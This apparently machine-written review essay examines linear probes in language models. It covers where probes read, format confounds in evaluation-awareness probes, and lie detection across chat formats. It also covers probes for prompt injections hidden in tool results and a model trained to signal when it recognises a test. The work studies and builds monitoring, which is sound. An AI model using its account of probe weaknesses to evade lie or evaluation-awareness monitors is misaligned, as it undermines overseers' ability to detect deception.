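All four reading probes were within the baseline's 95% confidence intervals, and all four control probes scored below the baseline. The baseline did about as well with only the imaginary user's messages, so the clues were in those messages, as expected when the instructions for writing the conversations asked for the attribute to show. When Garg trained the baseline on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that some of the clues were the writing model's style. As Garg points out, Llama-2-Chat may still have an internal picture of its user. But a lead of 2 or 3 points on data where word counts do just as well is weak evidence that the added phrase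 led the model to form a judgement about the user.

The same objection applies much less to the recall tasks, which Poulis and colleagues adapted from *The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark (2023). For the original datasets, Garg computed text-only baselines of 46% for the plain city sentences, 45% for the negated ones and 56% for the conjunctions, where chance is 50%.

Chen and colleagues' better evidence comes from real Reddit users. They gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 users and applied the gender probes without retraining. The reading probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and women) of 85%, and the control probe 70%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reading probe did better because its task was still to work out the user's gender, while the control probe faced a kind of request missing from its training data.

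Another possible reason is that the reading probe always comes after the same few words, so its activations may depend less on how a message ends. An irrelevant phrase such as "I think the weather today is" would test this, in the same way as the random words in front of the city sentences.

The control probes were better at changing the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues added each probe's direction to the activations while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, and checked whether the answers changed to suit the chosen kind of user. The control probes succeeded on about 117 of the 120 questions and the reading probes on about 105. The position where the model is about to name an attribute may be good for reading that attribute, but researchers may learn more about how the model uses it by probing at the end of an ordinary request.

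The evidence from lie detection is more mixed. *Did you lie?* (2026) trains a probe on the token where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied in its last message. This wording of the question worked better than the others the researchers tried.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) instead adds a complete exchange in which the user asks whether the response was truthful and the assistant says yes. This made almost no difference to AUROC in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters when the detector's training data and the task came from the same distribution. When they came from different datasets, detection in Llama models didn't improve on DolusChat, but improved a little on MASK and a lot on TrueFalseFacts. Detection in Qwen models got slightly to moderately worse.

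### Reading the answer before the model gives it

The main objection to asking a question first follows from the argument for it. If the colon is a good place to read because the model answers right after it, the probe may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. It would then be of little use for catching a model about to give a false answer, because its output would match that answer.

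Marks and Tegmark found signs of both a stored judgement and an upcoming answer. They gave Llama-2-13B two worked examples, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". In a second run, they replaced Chicago with Toronto, which makes the sentence true. They copied one hidden state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the model's prediction shifted from FALSE toward TRUE.

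Copying the states at the end of the prompt had a large effect. When Marks and Tegmark applied the model's output layer directly to these states, the top words were variants of "true", so the states encode the answer. Copying the states at the end of the sentence about the city also had a large effect, and they suggest that these states store whether the sentence is true. They then removed the worked examples and the closing cue, and found that the states at the full stop still separated true sentences from false ones. The near right angle between the directions for bare sentences and questions would make sense if the full stop holds a judgement and the colon at the end of the prompt holds an answer.

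Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much a probe adds to the upcoming answer. Their prompts list some premises and a possible conclusion, and ask whether the conclusion follows, with YES or NO as the only allowed answers. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid. The others contain one change that makes them invalid. The researchers compared their probes with a quantity called the margin:

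m = u · h

Here h is the final hidden state before the output, and u is the output layer's vector for YES minus its vector for NO. A positive margin favours YES. The margin has the same form as a linear probe, but its direction comes from the model, so it needs no training.

| Model | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
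| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model answers YES every time, so its written answers contain no information about validity. Its margin, however, already ranks valid conclusions well above invalid ones, though always on the YES side of the threshold. The probe therefore reveals less hidden knowledge than the written answers alone would suggest. Subtracting one fixed number from every margin raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin was only about 0.01.

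Probes should therefore be compared with the model's output scores, not just with the words it writes. Chen and colleagues compared their probes with written completions, which sometimes said "not specified" or left the attribute blank. In one example, they applied the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. The middle layers favoured the user's correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it with another response. A probe on the middle layers can thus be more accurate than the model's final answer by reading an answer that later layers suppress.

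Villuri and colleagues also tested whether their probes' performance depended on the premises. Removing the premises lowered the AUROC in the smallest model from 0.962 to 0.817, so the wording of the conclusion alone explained much of the signal. When the invalid conclusions merely swapped the roles of the people or things in them, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This control separates verification from plausibility, but it can't distinguish a stored judgement from an upcoming YES, because both would depend on the premises.

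The close agreement between question templates is more relevant. One template is worded for a TRUE or FALSE answer and another for YES or NO, so the shared direction can't depend on one particular answer word. It could still represent a general tendency to answer positively. For the template about whether the model is *able* to evaluate a statement, a literal answer would be "yes" whether the statement is true or false. If the models answered it literally, the next word would be the same for both classes and couldn't explain the probe's success. But Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' outputs, and a chat model might well treat the question as a request for a verdict.

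The two follow-up methods for detecting lies differ on this point as well. *Did you lie?* discards cases where an honest model falsely confesses, so all the remaining honest examples end in "no", and a probe can identify any lying example that ends in "yes" from that word alone. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the assistant's "yes" is the same for every example, so the probe can't use that word to separate lies from honest answers. It might still pick up, through attention, the answer the model would have given.

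### An experiment that could settle it

For almost all the prompts so far, the truth and the expected answer are the same, so a probe for either one would get about the same score. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a way to separate such targets. They gave models puzzles with several possible answers and asked them to write out their reasoning. They selected cases where the model mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one but later solved the puzzle, and took the token just before the first wrong candidate. They trained two probes of the same design at that token, one for the candidate about to appear and one for the final answer.

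In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was 96.6% accurate, compared with about 23% for guessing. The probe for the eventual answer was 22.1% accurate, compared with about 19%. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 86.7% and 24.0%. In both models, the probes recovered hardly any information about the eventual answer.

An answer probe doesn't necessarily read the next word. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions with a probe that could use all earlier positions in the reasoning, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the earlier experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. An attempt to match the two settings failed because the probe for the next candidate didn't train reliably.

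The same approach would work for truth. A researcher could put each sentence after "Is the following correct?" and again after "Is the following incorrect?", with "Answer:" at the end of both. For a true sentence, the right answer is "yes" in the first form and "no" in the second. If a frozen probe trained on the first form kept its AUROC near 1 on the second, it would be detecting truth. An AUROC near 0 would mean that it was detecting whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

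A result near 0.5 would be ambiguous. Suppose the hidden state has one coordinate for truth and one for the upcoming answer, each either +1 or −1. In the first form the two always agree, so the probe learns to add them, giving true sentences a score of 2 and false ones −2. In the second form they always disagree, so every sentence scores 0. The frozen probe would be at chance even though both properties could be read perfectly from the hidden state.

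To avoid this, the researcher could mix the two forms in equal numbers, so that truth no longer predicts the answer, and train one probe for truth and another for the answer. The model must be able to handle the negated question. Villuri and colleagues found that their smallest model could not. Its accuracy fell to 38%, because it rarely answered NO, and when it did, the conclusion was usually invalid and the right answer was now YES. The test should therefore include only sentences that the model answers correctly in both forms.

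Putting the question after the sentence would add a useful comparison. The activation at the sentence's full stop would be the same for both questions, since it can't depend on later text, while the colon would follow whichever question was asked. If a probe could read truth at the full stop but only the answer at the colon, the bare sentence would be the better place to look for a judgement. If a probe could still read truth at the colon when the answer was the opposite, the objection would fail for that model and task.

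## The case that probes read the format

A probe can learn any direction that separates the two classes, whatever that direction represents. If every positive example is a multiple-choice question and every negative one is a chat message, the probe can succeed just by detecting multiple-choice layout. A format confound is a difference in layout or wording that coincides with the label. On this view, many probes rely on format confounds because layout is often the easiest feature to find.

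Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects whether a prompt is a test. Along one coordinate of the activations, prompts in benchmark layout average 5 and casual ones average −5. Along another, tests average 0.5 and ordinary requests average −0.5. The standard deviation is 1 on both. If all the tests are in benchmark layout and all the ordinary requests are casual, the best linear classifier weights each coordinate by the gap between the class means. The score is therefore the second coordinate plus ten times the first. An ordinary request in benchmark layout then scores 49.5 on average, and the probe almost always classifies it as a test.

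If the researcher trains on all four combinations instead, layout no longer predicts the label. The probe has to use the second coordinate, which gives an accuracy of 69%. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't mean the model has no information about tests.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied this problem in contrast-consistent search, whose loss only rewards a probe for giving opposite, confident answers to the two texts of a contrast pair. They proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0.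 The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the feature.

To test what training does find, they gave the model Chinchilla-70B film reviews, each followed by a statement that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative". They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Besides contrast-consistent search, they tried two simpler methods that also work without labels, k-means clustering and principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. All three methods classified sentiment well without the random words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them. The two simpler methods separated Banana prompts from Shed prompts instead, and so did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some of them perfectly.

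This is surprising, because both texts of a contrast pair end in the same random word, so its effect should cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains it by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features. Say that along some direction the gap between the "positive" and "negative" texts is 5 when they end in "Banana" and 1 when they end in "Shed". Centring removes the average gap of 3, leaving +2 for every Banana review and −2 for every Shed review, which is the kind of two-way split the method looks for.

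Their remedy, cluster normalization, groups the reviews by the average activation of each pair and centres each group separately. In the example, this subtracts 5 from the Banana gaps and 1 from the Shed gaps, leaving no difference between the two words for the probe to detect. With Mistral-7B, it raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on reviews with random words from 53% to 77%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

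Because prompts in real datasets rarely end in "Banana", Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts containing an invented expert's opinion. Each prompt introduces Alice, whose answers everyone copies, and says that she thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. It ends with "I think it is" and the answer word. The unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt are the same. The effect was weaker in other models. The instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL showed it clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. In Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues found that accuracy on sentiment dropped to 56%, but only a few probes had learned Alice's opinion.

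In another version, the prompt only implies what Alice would think. Few-shot examples show her sorting texts by topic and giving wrong answers when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Every item has the same prefix, so nothing in the prefix distinguishes one item from another. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes still gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The evidence is thin, though. The two simpler methods still found the right topic, T5-FLAN-XXL did well with either prefix, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result in Mistral-7B. They suspect that a model of that size doesn't represent Alice's bias prominently enough.

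### Choosing a template without labels

Farquhar and colleagues then compared three templates that a researcher might plausibly choose, without planting a distraction. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default template gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" template first tells the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" template says that a Professor Smith was given these same instructions and that the professor's responses follow. In Chinchilla-70B, the unsupervised probes were less accurate with the default template than with either of the others.

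Farquhar and colleagues argue that no principle identifies the right template. A researcher could pick the one with the highest accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires labels, and the method is meant for cases without them. They also argue that a probe for knowledge shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal interpretation. This second argument is weaker, because a warning about myths is relevant to a dataset full of them and may get the model to work out the truth more clearly, as a question about correctness might.

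Using many templates didn't solve the problem either. Burns and colleagues used several for each dataset, but Farquhar and colleagues found no systematic benefit over using one. A single template was slightly worse on some combinations of model and dataset and slightly better on others.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the comparison on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and found their results on it too noisy to interpret. The table gives their accuracies for Mistral-7B.

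| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Top principal component, cluster normalization | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Contrast-consistent search, cluster normalization | 65% | 74% | 76% |

Cluster normalization had undone much of the effect of random words, but it barely changed the effect of the template. The probe trained with labels did equally well under all three templates, so truth was just as readable with the default template. But truth was less prominent relative to everything else in the activations, which made it harder to find with an unsupervised method, since such a method finds whatever is most prominent.

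These results are about unsupervised probes, but most probes in current research are trained with labels. Using "Banana" doesn't help a supervised probe, because the word appears equally often in both classes. But when the format differs between the classes, training with labels doesn't stop a probe from reading the format, because doing so gets the labels right.

### Ordinary requests rewritten as tests

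Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being used, are at particular risk of reading the format. Researchers often train them to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, which differ in layout, subject and tone as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated purpose from layout by collecting prompts for all four combinations of the two.

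The benchmark questions come from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover academic subjects, school science and arithmetic. The ordinary requests are the first messages of real conversations in the ShareGPT collection. To put requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. The tests in casual format are the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

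Probes could have used length to separate benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages, because the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message only 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew equally many ShareGPT messages from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts from each source. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained one version only on benchmark questions and casual requests, the usual contrast, and the other on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how many prompts each probe labelled as tests at layer 24.

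| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first turns | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe followed the format in every row. The other layers gave nearly the same results, so the choice of layer doesn't explain them. Tone doesn't explain them either. When Devbunova had the ShareGPT messages rewritten in formal academic language but kept them free-form, the usual probe labelled almost none of them as tests. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included an answer, which made the effect look smaller. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as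 tests.

It is less clear that the usual probe was wrong about the rewritten messages, whose labels depend on where the text came from. Once a user's request has been rewritten as a question with options A to D, most people would also take it for a test, and the model may classify it the same way. The probe could then be detecting that classification, which the model based on the layout.

There is some evidence that models rely on such cues. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognizes an evaluation. With no system prompt, the model added the sign to 90.8% of its answers to MMLU questions, 7.7% of its answers to real user conversations from the WildChat dataset, and none of its answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests in ordinary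 prose. The training may have strengthened this dependence on exam-like cues, but the original model also had it to some degree, identifying 34.5% of MMLU prompts as test questions in its written reasoning, compared with 0.5% of HarmBench prompts.

### Did the second probe learn what a test is?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the drop from 94.5% to 7.2% as recovering a genuine signal of context. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the usual probe follows format.

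One problem is the casual tests, because the first turn of a MuTual dialogue is a line of conversation without the question that would make it a test item. That line may not suggest an evaluation at all, so the usual probe's score of 0% is hardly an error. The second probe's score of 100% is suspiciously high, and the simplest explanation is that this probe learned to recognize MuTual.

Devbunova pooled the four kinds of prompt and held out a random 20% of the pool, so every dataset in the test set was also in the training set. If each kind of prompt forms its own cluster in the activations, there are four cluster centres in 4,096 dimensions. A flat boundary can divide four points into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie in one plane. A linear probe can then put the benchmark questions and MuTual on one side and both kinds of ShareGPT message on the other, whether or not the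 model represents the difference between a test and a request.

A simple control would be to train another probe on a meaningless grouping, such as one with benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages in one class and MuTual turns and rewritten messages in the other. If this control probe scored as well as the second probe, the second probe's accuracy would not be evidence of evaluation awareness. A better test would be to leave a whole dataset out of training and check whether the probe classifies it correctly.

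Devbunova tried both probes on 920 prompts from two new datasets, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. These prompts are tests, but neither probe labelled any of them as tests. Training on all four combinations removed most of the errors on rewritten messages but did not produce a probe that recognizes tests in general. All these results come from one model and from linear probes, so other models or other kinds of probe might behave differently.

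### Matched pairs

One way to avoid the confound is to keep benchmark layout out of the training data. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts taken from earlier work. One prompt in a pair might tell the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe direction is the average difference between the paired prompts' activations at the last token. Multiple-choice layout can't have contributed to that difference, because the prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic.

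Heidari and colleagues then tested the direction on 100 WildChat prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models they tested, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. They conclude that surface features of the datasets are unlikely to dominate the direction.

This reply is only half successful because the test sets, unlike the training pairs, aren't matched. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length. A direction learned from matched pairs can still separate two datasets by differences like these. For example, the word "evaluator" might push activations toward those of formal text in general, and one dataset might be more formal than the other.

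Other details also suggest that the direction doesn't cleanly represent being tested. The AUROC fell below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, so the best layer's result overstates the probe's performance. In Nemotron, the largest model, the probe's score averaged over all tokens had an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and later layers. Scores that had indicated a test on GSM8K and TruthfulQA indicated an ordinary conversation on MASK.

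Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with random directions, which stayed near 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to track style or length, so this control can't rule out that the probe relies on those features. A text-only baseline on the same 200 prompts would show how easy the prompts are to tell apart by their words alone.

Donnelly and colleagues tested a direction from the same 16 pairs on their trained Qwen model, where the section sign shows whether the model recognized each prompt as an evaluation. Neither this direction nor any of the nine other linear probes they tried reliably predicted the sign. But they built the probes on the original model, and the extra training may have shifted the relevant activations. The result weakens the claim that this direction detects evaluation awareness, though it doesn't show that the direction detects format.

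### Queries with misleading words

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a probe can go beyond surface wording, though on a different subject. The study trained probes to predict what a user's request would require of an AI agent, using three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent needs outside information, whether it has to process that information, and whether it has to change something in the world, for instance by making a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

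Choo and colleagues compared the probes with three text-only baselines. One used single words and word pairs, another used a mixture of word and letter sequences, and the third used sentence embeddings from another model. On 920 ordinary requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were 94% accurate, and the baselines were between 83% and 86% accurate. Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One mentions a report called "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the agent must check live inventory, but the answer is already in the request.

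| Accuracy on misleading requests | Llama 3.1 8B probe | Best text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 73% | 65% |
| Processing | 67% | 56% |
| Change in the world | 97% | 79% |
| All three labels correct | 60% | 39% |

The first three rows cover only the requests designed to mislead on that label. Probes for three other models had joint accuracies of 58% to 62%, so the advantage isn't unique to Llama. A probe that only counted words should have failed along with the baselines.

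However, Llama's joint accuracy was 34 points lower on requests with misleading words than on ordinary ones, so much of the original 94% depended on cues that are usually right. Choo and colleagues also accept that some stylistic shortcuts may remain, since some of their labels go together with particular source datasets. The experiment shows that probes can use more than vocabulary, but it doesn't test what they would do if the layout changed, because only the wording of the requests varies and the chat template stays the same.

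### When a confound has been shown

A researcher shows a format confound by changing the format, keeping the property of interest fixed, and finding that the probe's output changes with the format. The random-word experiment fully meets this standard because each review got its word at random. Devbunova's rewrites meet it if the property is the prompt's purpose, since a user's request is still a user's request after rewriting, but not if the property is what the model believes about the prompt, which the rewriting may also have changed.

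Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, claim to have shown that a probe distinguishing three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B relied on format. They took the deductive problems from one dataset, the inductive ones from a second and the abductive ones (which ask for the best explanation) from a third. The probe was 100% accurate. If format and label merely coincide in the data, a confound is possible but has not been demonstrated. To test for one, they used a regression to remove whatever the source dataset, number of answer options and response length could predict about the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

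That fall was almost inevitable because each dataset supplied only one kind of reasoning, so removing the effect of the dataset gave all three classes nearly the same average activation. Logistic regression can't do better than guessing when balanced classes have the same average, so it would have failed even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the regression may have removed genuine signal. When they kept only the two datasets with four answer options, the probe remained almost perfect, so the number of options doesn't fully explain its accuracy. Vocabulary, subject matter or reasoning could explain the rest.

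Text-only baselines also leave open what a probe reads. Villuri and colleagues report that ten simple features of a model's written answer predict whether it is correct at least as well as hidden-state probes do in the usual setting, where the model writes freely. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that surface form also largely separates the classes in a standard test set for evaluation awareness. When a baseline matches a probe, the probe's score is no longer evidence that it has found something beyond the text. The match doesn't show that the probe uses the same features, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. If the probe beats the baseline, that rules out only the baseline's features as the explanation for its score.

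It is better to build the data so that the shortcut doesn't work. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives the example of a probe for correct answers, trained on easy questions about older facts and questions about events after the model's training cutoff. The probe can succeed by detecting "2025" in a question. Researchers can remove that shortcut by adding questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, and scoring the probe only on questions about older facts.

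Villuri and colleagues used a task in which an ant moves around a grid. The prompt lists the ant's moves and claims a final position, and the false positions are the correct answers to other items. A classifier given only the claimed position scores exactly 0.5, which is chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the margin between the model's own output scores. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out intermediate steps, the probe scored only 0.58. The format of the claimed answer does not easily explain why the probe did better where the model could do more of the computation.

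## What chat formatting does to a probe

Researchers usually train truth probes on plain statements, but a lie detector for a chatbot has to work on conversations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested whether a probe still works after that change. They turned 5,202 true or false statements on six topics into three kinds of short conversation, each ending with a true or false claim by the assistant. They made longer conversations by adding small talk after the claim, then made a second version of every conversation by adding a fixed closing phrase. They ran them all through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and gave the probe the activation of the last token.

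The researchers prepared the assistant's claims in advance, so neither model chose to make them. A "lie" in this study is just a false claim, and the results don't bear on deliberate deception.

### When the lie comes earlier

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens left one topic out of training each time and tested the probe on that topic in another format, so both the subject matter and the layout were new. A probe trained on plain statements did well on the short conversations, especially in Ministral, but very poorly on the longer ones. A probe trained on one of the short conversation formats also did poorly on all the longer ones, so the step from statements to chat wasn't the cause. A different type of truth probe from earlier work had the same weakness.

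The small talk comes after the lie, so it can't change the activation at the lie. Only the position where the probe reads has moved. The signal the probe picks up in a short conversation is still present in the long one, at an earlier token.

A developer could therefore score each assistant message as it ends, instead of scoring the conversation once. The lie would then always come last, as in the short formats, although there could be far more conversation before it. But more readings produce more false alarms. If 1% of honest messages set off the detector and these errors are independent, about 10% of honest conversations with ten assistant messages will contain a false alarm.

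To see what had happened at the new read position, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found the two directions in which the short conversations varied most in layer 18 of Llama, then projected the long conversations onto the same plane. The points for the long conversations looked completely different and were so close together that the researchers had to enlarge the plot. Most of the variation seen in the short conversations was missing from the long ones in that plane, but truth might still be readable in another direction. Refitting a probe on the long conversations would show whether it is.

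### A phrase at the end

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that after small talk, the last token draws less information from the lie. To counter this, they ended every training and test conversation with a key phrase prompting the model to consider whether the conversation contains truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations for all three formats, even when the long conversations were built on a different format from the training ones.

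A control phrase, an instruction to count the letters in the conversation, worked less well than the key phrase but better than no phrase. Part of the improvement therefore comes from giving every conversation the same ending, and the rest from asking about truth.

In the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, transfer between tasks was about as good with random words and an answer cue as with bare sentences. But their bare sentences all ended in a full stop already, so a standard ending had little to correct. In the conversations, the short and long versions have different text at the position the probe reads, and a fixed phrase removes that difference.

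The key phrase didn't improve transfer from one short format to another, and in some cases made it slightly worse. On average over all the test formats, the gain was much larger than the loss. But if the claim of interest always comes last, the phrase is unnecessary and may do a little harm.

A monitoring program could add the phrase to a copy of the conversation, so the user wouldn't have to see it. But as with other questions, the probe may only be reading the verdict the model is about to give, and Ichmoukhamedov and Martens don't compare the probe with the model's own answer.

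### Judging a single conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each topic within each format before training and testing. This suits their question of whether the truth direction carries over. They expected the right threshold to depend on the prompt and chose to leave it out of the test. The centring also rules out a shift in the mean activation as the cause of the failure on long conversations, which leaves rotation of the truth direction or loss of separation between true and false statements.

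However, the accuracies are too optimistic for a detector that has to classify a single conversation. Centring requires the mean of many conversations in the same format and on the same topic. With only one conversation, the mean is that conversation's own activation, so subtracting it leaves a vector of zeros and every conversation gets the same score.

A developer could use the mean of past conversations instead, but would have to sort them by format and topic first. Many real conversations cover several topics, and their lengths vary continuously, so it isn't obvious which mean to subtract. The past conversations would also need a balance of true and false claims. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens acknowledge that their probe can't be used directly on a single conversation. They suggest somehow inferring the right centre or training a separate threshold for each format.

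### Markers as read positions

Probes often read activations at the markers that close a chat prompt, even though these markers are the same whatever the user wrote. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives several reasons for reading the last token of the prompt: its activation can summarize the whole prompt, that activation is one step from the scores for the first word of the answer, and the model hasn't yet generated any text that could affect the probe.

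Which tokens these are, and how many, depends on the model. Dong and colleagues studied malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and they list how the prompt ends for each of their eight models. The table shows the tokens from the assistant's role name onward.

| Model | Tokens from the role name to the end of the prompt | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | "assistant" | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | "assistant", line break | 2 |
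| GLM-5.2 | assistant marker, reasoning marker | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and 27B | "assistant", line break, reasoning marker, line break | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | "assistant", line break, then two reasoning markers, each followed by a blank line | 6 |
| Kimi-K3 | "assistant", quotation mark, separator, opening marker, "think", separator | 6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, after a user's message | "model", line break | 2 |
| Gemma-4-31B, after a tool result | none | 0 |

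"The last token of the prompt" is therefore a role name in GPT-oss, a line break in Qwen3-8B and a separator in Kimi-K3. Even two sizes of Qwen3.5 have prompt templates with different endings.

Gemma's two prompt endings may create a format confound. Dong and colleagues label a prompt positive if the latest tool result contains an attack. At the start of a task, the agent hasn't used any tools, so the label is always negative and the prompt ends with the "model" header. After a tool result, the prompt usually ends with the marker that closes the result. A probe can therefore recognize many negatives from the token at the read position alone.

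The study's Gemma data include 61,153 agent runs and 191,907 negative prompts, so about a third of the negatives come from the start of a run. These negatives probably account for only a small part of the probe's success. The probe's AUROC for Gemma was 0.951, and if a third of the test negatives came from the start of a run and the probe ranked them all correctly, its AUROC on the rest would still be about 0.93.

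Across the eight models, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on types of task, attacks and system prompts absent from training. Untrained random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. Dong and colleagues also trained separate probes at six read positions in two of the models. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, which they chose using the same test data.

| Read position | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
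|---|---|---|
| Four neighbouring tokens around the assistant marker | 0.973 to 0.980 | 0.925 to 0.944 |
| After the model's reasoning | 0.935 | 0.837 |
| After the model's tool call | 0.794 | 0.712 |

The choice among the four neighbouring marker tokens hardly mattered when a new probe was trained at each one. But when Dong and colleagues moved a frozen probe from one of these tokens to another in Qwen3.5-9B, its performance depended on the layer, and a probe could transfer better from one token to another than the other way round. The activations at neighbouring markers contain much the same information, but they don't encode it along the same direction. Anyone who adds or removes a single marker should therefore retrain the probe or at least test it again.

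### How far back a marker reaches

A marker can carry information from all the text before it, but recent text may influence it more. Dong and colleagues trained another probe on Qwen3-8B to detect whether an attack had appeared anywhere earlier in the conversation, rather than in the latest tool result. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93 across test sets, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the original probe. This agrees with the finding that earlier lies are harder to detect, although the drop here is much smaller.

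One likely reason is that this probe's training data included earlier attacks, whereas Ichmoukhamedov and Martens trained on short conversations and tested on long ones. The probe could also have used signs of a long conversation as a shortcut, since an agent is more likely to have encountered an attack the longer it works.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested what happens when a probe trained on ordinary text is applied to a marker. They studied eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To build the wellbeing probe, for example, they had each model answer neutral questions under a happy and a sad system prompt, and averaged the activations over each response. They then applied the frozen probes in ten-turn conversations, to each whole assistant response and to the token where it begins.

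A probe's score at the marker and its score on the response were positively correlated in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The median correlation was 0.45 for wellbeing and between 0.32 and 0.37 for the other states. In 23 combinations, the score at the marker was more closely related to the same probe's score on the response than to any other probe's. The probes therefore detect something relevant at the marker before the response exists. But a correlation of 0.45 means the two scores share only about a fifth of their variation. The two exceptions were both for the interest probe, where the correlation was about −0.2, so higher scores at the marker tended to go with slightly lower scores on the response.

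Martorell and Bianchi also measured how much the marker depends on the user's latest message. They compared the token that opens the assistant's reply after the user's real next message with the same token after a question that asked the model, for example, to rate its happiness from 0 to 9. The question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. An unrelated question about the length of the last response shifted it by the same amount.

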